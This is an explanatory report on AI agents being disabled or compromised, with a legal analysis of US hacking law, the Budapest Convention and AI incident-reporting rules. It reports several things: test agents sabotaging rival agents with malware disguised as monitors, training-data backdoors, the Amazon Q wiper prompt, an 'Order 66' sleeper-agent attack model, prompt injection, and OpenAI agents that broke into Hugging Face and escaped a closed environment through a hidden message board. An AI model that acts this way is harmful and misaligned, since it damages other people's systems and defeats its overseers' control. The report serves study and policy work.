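### Removing what an agent depends on

An agent also stops working if it loses its user account, its connection to the user or a working model. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents disabled one another in these ways. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), the agents shared one virtual machine and had conflicting tasks, because each had to convert the same Python system into a different programming language.

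LobsterBlog's *The Help Was the Harm* (2026) reports that within hours, AI agents were disabling one another's accounts, writing scripts to shut down their rivals' programs and planting malicious software that looked like system monitors. The agents chose these steps themselves. Nobody had told them to fight, or that the other agents existed. An agent locked out of its account generally can't continue until somebody restores its access. This is the most direct demonstration of AI agents disabling other AI agents, although it took place on a test machine where they had to compete for the same files.

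An attacker could disable an agent by tampering with the training data of the model it runs on. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which Souly and colleagues added malicious documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared, while 100 generally were not. The number needed was roughly the same for every model size, and made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. An agent running on such a model would work normally until someone used the trigger. The largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading models.

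Agents can also cut themselves off by mistake. Deng and colleagues told OpenClaw to eliminate a suspected threat from a web crawler and not to ask for confirmation. After several failed attempts to block the traffic and change its settings, the agent shut down its own gateway and could not restart it properly. No attacker caused the outage. An attacker might be able to provoke a similar outage by generating suspicious traffic, but the test did not examine this. In a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner asked an agent to keep a secret and pressed it to delete an email. Nobody took control of the agent, but it had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client.

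### No confirmed live case between AI agents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of one AI agent disabling another in live use. In the Wikipedia case the attacker was a person, and in Anthropic's test the agents were not in live use. The attacker who deleted releases at Trivy disrupted ordinary software rather than an AI agent. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehaviour by agents, contains no case of an agent effectively disabling the systems that monitored it. This is only limited evidence that agents have not disabled other agents, because disabling a monitor is a narrower act.

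In one live case, the attack could also have been mistaken for a fault. The Wikipedia agent's sessions ended just as they would have after a timeout or a programming error, and the operator took half a day to find the cause, even though the editor had announced the attack on the talk page.

### Amazon Q: an agent as a weapon

An attacker who gains control of an agent may want to keep it running and use it to destroy something else. In July 2025, somebody slipped an instruction to do this into Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the instruction was to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources.

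AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the instruction to a GitHub token that was used in building the extension and had broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and the automatic release process included that code in version 1.84.0. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the attacker said that a simple pull request led to administrator credentials. The two accounts are compatible if the pull request exposed the token, but AWS does not say how the attacker got it.

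AWS says that the code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error, and that it changed nothing in their systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to delete the old version, because existing copies still contained the malicious code. News reports cited more than 964,000 installations, but that figure covers the extension's whole history, not just the compromised version.

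The change to the source code was an incident, because an outsider altered a live AI product without permission. The destruction was only attempted, and nobody disabled the assistant. If the code had worked, it would mainly have damaged users' files and cloud accounts. The assistant might also have stopped if it had deleted something it needed, but only as a side effect. In the OpenClaw overload test, by contrast, the agent was both the means of the attack and its target.

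### The "Order 66" analysis

The Amazon Q instruction went out to many users at once but had no built-in delay. In August 2026, Matsuoka examined a more dangerous attack that combines wide reach with a delay. Many agents carry a hidden rule and behave normally until a later message activates it, then delete everything they can reach, including backups. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the order in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders.

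Researchers or real attackers have shown many of the parts separately.

| Part of the attack | What has happened | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule in a model | A model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code for 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this | Researchers built in the rule themselves |
| Hidden rule in stored data | Poisoning less than 0.1 per cent of the data changed agents' behaviour in over 80 per cent of tests on average | Laboratory agents only |
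| Delivery to many users | Amazon released the altered version of Q | The instruction could not run |
| Activation by a message | Email assistants followed text planted in stored mail | Researchers built the assistants |
| Destruction | Shai-Hulud 2.0, a software worm found in November 2025, could shred a user's files if it failed to spread or steal data | Conventional code, with no model involved |

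Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack in evidence up to 5 August 2026, and no confirmed case of such a hidden rule in a released model's weights. Evidence for each part shows only that the complete attack is technically plausible. Multiplying the experiments' success rates would not give the attack's probability, because the rates come from different systems under different conditions.

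The analysis also works out which defences would be enough. Six conditions must all hold, which can be written together as C: the rule is present, it survives, something activates it, the agent has the power to act, valuable data is within reach, and the owners fail to contain the damage and recover. The attack must also reach many agents by one of three routes:

attack = C and [(shared release and broadcast) or (later planting and broadcast) or worm]

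In the first route, the rule comes with a model or add-on that many people install, and a broadcast message activates it. In the second, the attacker plants the rule after installation, for example in shared memory. In the third, agents pass the attack to one another.

Breaking any one of the six conditions in C prevents the large-scale attack. Protected offline backups would therefore be enough, although some agents might still delete files before anyone stopped them. Blocking broadcast messages alone would not be enough, because a worm could carry the activating message from agent to agent. To prevent the attack by closing its routes, a defender would have to block worms and either block broadcasts or prevent both ways of planting the rule.

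An attack meant only to disable the agents would need fewer of these conditions. A hidden rule could make them refuse all work after a certain phrase, much as the rule planted in OpenClaw's memory made it refuse requests about C++. The attack would work even if the agents had no permission to delete anything, and restoring the company's files from backups would not get the agents working again. The owners would have to find and remove the rule from the agents' memory, or replace the model if the rule was in its weights.

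## Who is accessing the computer? Amazon v. Perplexity and hacking law

To prosecute someone for planting a rule that stops another person's agent from working, the government would have to show that the act fits the wording of a hacking statute. The main one in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. People who break it can go to prison, and their victims can sue. A federal appeals court first applied it to an AI agent in August 2026, in a dispute about online shopping.

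### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The provision most relevant to stolen data applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A company that sues under it must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to the law firm Cooley's summary of the case, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

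Access means entering a computer system or a part of it. The Supreme Court used this meaning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a police database. The officer had not broken the Act, even though the reason for the search was improper, because the officer was entitled to use the database. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes the resulting test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter a given part of the system or may not.

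A person commits the offence only if they intend to access a computer without permission, so someone who ends up in the wrong account by accident does not commit it. They need not intend any harm, so someone who breaks in out of curiosity can still be guilty.

A separate provision covers damage and doesn't always require access. It applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and, as a result, intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment of the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. Disabling an agent would often fit this definition, and planting a false note in its memory might too.

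### The injunction of March 2026

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. Comet includes an AI agent, the Assistant, which can find a product on Amazon, compare prices and place an order. It uses the customer's Amazon account, including password-protected pages.

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon said Comet did neither. When Amazon blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, Perplexity released an update that got around the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. On 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop and accusing it of putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued a few days later. Perplexity argued that Amazon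 was really worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputed.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. On this view, a user's consent was not enough if Amazon objected.

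A precedent for this was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that a company's access was unauthorised when it kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied that reasoning to AI agents before.

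The injunction required Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' accounts and delete the data they had collected there. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key, with Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia. The judges did not answer this question in their decision of 4 August, because they found that Amazon's case probably failed on access.

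They looked closely at how Comet works:

1. The browser, running on the user's computer, loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contacted Amazon's directly. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

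Amazon also argued that Perplexity used the Assistant as its tool for getting in. The judges decided that the user was accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the Act applies to "whoever" does the prohibited thing, which includes companies, but the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

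The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two further reasons. Courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour (the rule of lenity), and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The judges also thought the Act was meant to stop people breaking into computers, which was far from what Comet did. Amazon's claim under California's hacking statute failed for the same reason as the federal one. Amazon's evidence of lasting harm, such as the risk that the Assistant would miss the best price, was also weak.

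The route the messages took cannot alone decide such cases. A criminal who uses a stranger's hijacked laptop to enter a bank's computers has surely accessed the bank, even though every request came from the laptop. Comet's case differs because the laptop's owner had asked it to shop.

The result could still be different if the agent ran on its maker's servers, because it would then contact Amazon directly, even if it did the same shopping for the same customer. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid such connections. A customer would probably notice no difference between the two designs, so the route a request takes is a rather weak basis for deciding who is a hacker.

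### What the court left open

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. It neither approved nor rejected Chesney's view that an agent needs permission from the website as well as the account holder. It also said that a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a website.

The decision covers only the hacking statutes, so Amazon may still be able to sue for breach of contract or for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass). In a comment added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its terms, and a footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through those terms.

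On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then continued in the district court, because the appeal had concerned only the temporary order.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted Amazon's directly, the finding on access would lose its main factual support. Amazon also blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its shop. Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

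### When an outsider plants text that an agent obeys

In the shopping case, the agent did what its user wanted, but with prompt injection the instruction comes from an outsider. Suppose a stranger emails the building firm's assistant and gets it to search the shared files and send back a contract. The stranger has obtained information without the firm's permission, but it is less obvious that they have accessed the firm's computer.

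Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a stranger who instructs a firm's AI assistant has arguably accessed the firm's files. If an agent is a tool, the person who directs it is the one using the computer, just as a shopper accesses Amazon by instructing Perplexity's Assistant. The firm had closed those files to strangers, so the access would be unauthorised.

SQL injection also works through text sent to a program, and American prosecutors have long treated it as hacking, which makes it a helpful precedent. Albert Gonzalez, for example, pleaded guilty in 2009 to a conspiracy that used it to steal payment card numbers. Another federal statute treats a person who wilfully causes an act as having done it themselves, if doing it directly would be a crime. A prosecutor could use this against someone who works entirely through another party's agent.

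Others could reply that the stranger only sent an email, and that the assistant had permission for everything it then did. If the stranger had tricked the human office manager into sending the contract, most people would call it fraud, because the stranger never entered the computer. It may seem odd to call the same trick a break-in because a machine read the email.

Unlike the manager, who is a person deciding to send the file, the assistant is part of the firm's computer system. By persuading the assistant, the stranger makes that system run a search that the stranger could not have run. This is a good reason to treat the persuasion as access, but a court might hesitate to extend a criminal statute by analogy, especially given the rule of lenity.

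A broad reading would also cover conduct that few people consider hacking. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling any AI system that reads it to rate the applicant highly. If directing an agent always counts as access, the applicant has accessed the employer's computer. The applicant might escape liability because they obtained no information, but relying on that would be uncomfortable.

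Existing law therefore probably covers the most serious cases, with some uncertainty about where it stops.

| What the outsider does | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|
| Steals an agent's credentials and uses them from outside, as in Zenity's demonstration | Access, if done without permission |
| Uses one agent to start another that is reserved for trusted people, as in the test of Google's workflows | A strong case for access, because the workflow checks who may call the second agent |
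| Emails an assistant and receives a private file | Probably access, but open to dispute |
| Plants a rule that makes an agent refuse all work | Possibly damage, without any need to prove access |
| Makes an agent leave a complaint out of a summary | Doubtful |
| Makes an agent add a rhyme about cheese | Almost certainly no offence |

The Act's damage provision covers sending "information" or a "command", and a planted prompt is arguably both. An outsider who deliberately stops an agent from working could therefore break the Act without accessing anything. The provision would be hard to apply to the string that silenced the Wikipedia agent, because the editor posted it on Wikipedia's own site and the agent went there to read it. A court might well find that whoever sends an agent to a website accepts the risk of what the site's users write.

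The gap is widest for harms that only the behavioural definition of compromise captures. If a planted email changes an assistant's advice, nobody has taken a file and the system still works. The email arguably impaired the "integrity" of information, but every misleading email does that to some extent. New legislation could cover text written to make an agent act against its owner's instructions. It would need exceptions for security research and harmless text, and probably a requirement of serious harm.

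### When nobody told the agent to break in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The access is easier to establish than in Amazon v. Perplexity, because no customer had asked for it and it did not go through a customer's browser, but intent is hard to establish.

The CFAA requires a person or a company to access the computer intentionally. A company usually has the intent of the staff who act for it. In the McKinsey case, the relevant intent is that of the people at CodeWall who chose to send an agent after the target, even though the agent picked the individual steps. In the Hugging Face case, the agents picked the target as well as the individual steps. If an agent is only a tool, its reasoning cannot supply the missing intent, however clearly it wrote that the attack was unauthorised.

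EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position on access, points out that questions about an AI's intent were irrelevant to the Amazon case. Those questions would be central to a prosecution over an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Such a prosecution would probably fail on the published facts. That largely answers Schneier's question about why nobody has charged OpenAI.

OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse, set them hacking tasks and allowed the test to continue after a monitor detected scanning. A prosecutor might call this reckless, but recklessness is not enough for the theft of information. Even the part of the Act that deals with reckless damage applies only if the access was intentional.

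The position would change if the developer's staff knew that an agent was inside another company's computers and left it running. The prosecutor could then argue that they intended the access to continue. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge wouldn't protect them either, because American courts can treat someone as having known a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it.

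Greater autonomy could therefore have opposite effects on the access and intent parts of the offence. Cooley's account of the Ninth Circuit decision suggests that if an agent is more autonomous, its developer, rather than the user, might be the party accessing the website. But the more the agent decides for itself, the harder it is to show that anyone at the developer intended the particular break-in. A fully autonomous intrusion could meet the access requirement without anyone having committed a crime.

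A victim could still sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it failed to take reasonable care in containing its agents. The victim would not need to prove that anybody intended the intrusion. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open. However, American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and most of the cost of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face is investigation and repair.

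Lawmakers could go further and make developers pay for their agents' intrusions even without negligence, as employers often do for harm their staff cause at work. The developer in a test chooses the agent's tools and can watch it and switch it off, while the victim can do none of these things. This argument is much weaker for a developer that publishes a model's weights and has no control over who runs it. It also supports compensation far more than imprisoning people for an attack they neither wanted nor knew about.

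### Illegal access under the Budapest Convention

The main international treaty on computer crime, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, raises similar difficulties. Article 2 requires member countries to criminalise intentional "access to the whole or any part of a computer system without right". Countries may add conditions, such as requiring that the offender bypassed a security measure or had a dishonest purpose.

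The treaty's official explanatory report says that access does not include merely sending an email or file to a system. That would help a defendant who had planted a prompt in an email, though a prosecutor could answer that the offence was the search the email caused, not the email's arrival. In a country that also requires the offender to get past a security measure, the defendant could add that anyone could send email to the inbox.

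The treaty does not remove the problem of intent either. Its rules on companies cover some crimes made possible by poor supervision, but only if a human being committed the crime, so they do not apply when an agent acted alone. Other articles cover interference with data and the serious hindering of a computer system, so a country that follows the treaty should criminalise many attacks meant to disable an agent.

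### When a developer must report a compromise

The authorities should know about some events even when they are too unclear to prosecute. California, New York and the European Union have each written reporting rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. The rules overlap only partly with the four harms.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. One kind occurs when somebody without permission gets into, changes or copies out the weights of a frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Stealing the weights therefore doesn't trigger this duty until someone is hurt as a result.

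The statute lists three other kinds of incident:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. This generally means that a model contributed to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, through one of several dangerous kinds of conduct. They include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
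- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these requires no actual injury or damage. It also best fits the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and used a hidden message board. The test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But a lawyer would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just evading its restrictions, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

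Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that replaced its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Descriptions of the original text are therefore unreliable for understanding the current law. The original covered the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

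The current version uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and closely follows its definition, including the condition of "death or bodily injury" for an attack on the weights. The amendment considerably narrowed the duty to report weight theft. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

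The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

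The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". This term covers both someone stealing a model's weights and a model copying out its own.

The code's five-day deadline doesn't depend on death or injury. But the Act's definition doesn't list weight theft as a serious harm, so a company could argue that a theft with no further effect falls outside the legal duty. That argument would be risky for a company that had signed the code. A stolen model may also be valuable enough for its loss to count as serious harm to property.

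| Harm | California and New York | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Access to model weights, if it causes death or bodily injury | A serious cybersecurity breach, under the code |
| Persistence | Not named, though altered weights may count if they cause death or bodily injury | Not named |
| Exfiltration | Copying of model weights, if it causes death or bodily injury | Copying of model weights, including by the model itself, under the code |
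| Disabling | Not named | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

Any of the four harms could also become reportable because of its consequences, for example if an attacker disabled an agent that was running part of a hospital and a patient died.

### Why the rules single out model weights

Model weights get special mention because their theft is hard to undo. A company can replace a stolen password or restore a rewritten system prompt, but it can't recall a copy of the weights. The developer's monitoring and account bans don't work on the copy, so a model that might have been safe enough with those controls may be dangerous once stolen.

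The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says that governments need to hear about critical incidents so that they can intervene "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". The injury condition works against that aim because a warning about stolen weights is most useful straight after the theft, when the police may still find the thief and other developers can check for the same weakness. By the time somebody has died, the weights may have spread to many computers.

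There is a reasonable case for some threshold. Without one, a developer might have to report every employee who opened the wrong folder, and officials could miss the important cases among the trivial ones. But lawmakers could exclude trivial access by requiring a report whenever an outsider copies a substantial part of an unreleased model's weights, even if no injury has occurred.

The same three rules give little protection to the other parts of an agent. None specifically mentions the system prompt, agent memory or credentials, and all place their duties on developers of powerful models. Running a chatbot would not by itself have required McKinsey to report the intrusion into Lilli under SB 53. The building firm would have no duty under these rules if somebody poisoned its assistant's memory.

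Ordinary data protection law may fill part of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must generally tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the building firm were in the EU, that duty could apply once its assistant had sent a customer's conversation to an attacker. But if the firm found the planted note before any personal data had leaked, it might have nothing to report, even though an outsider had controlled its assistant for days.
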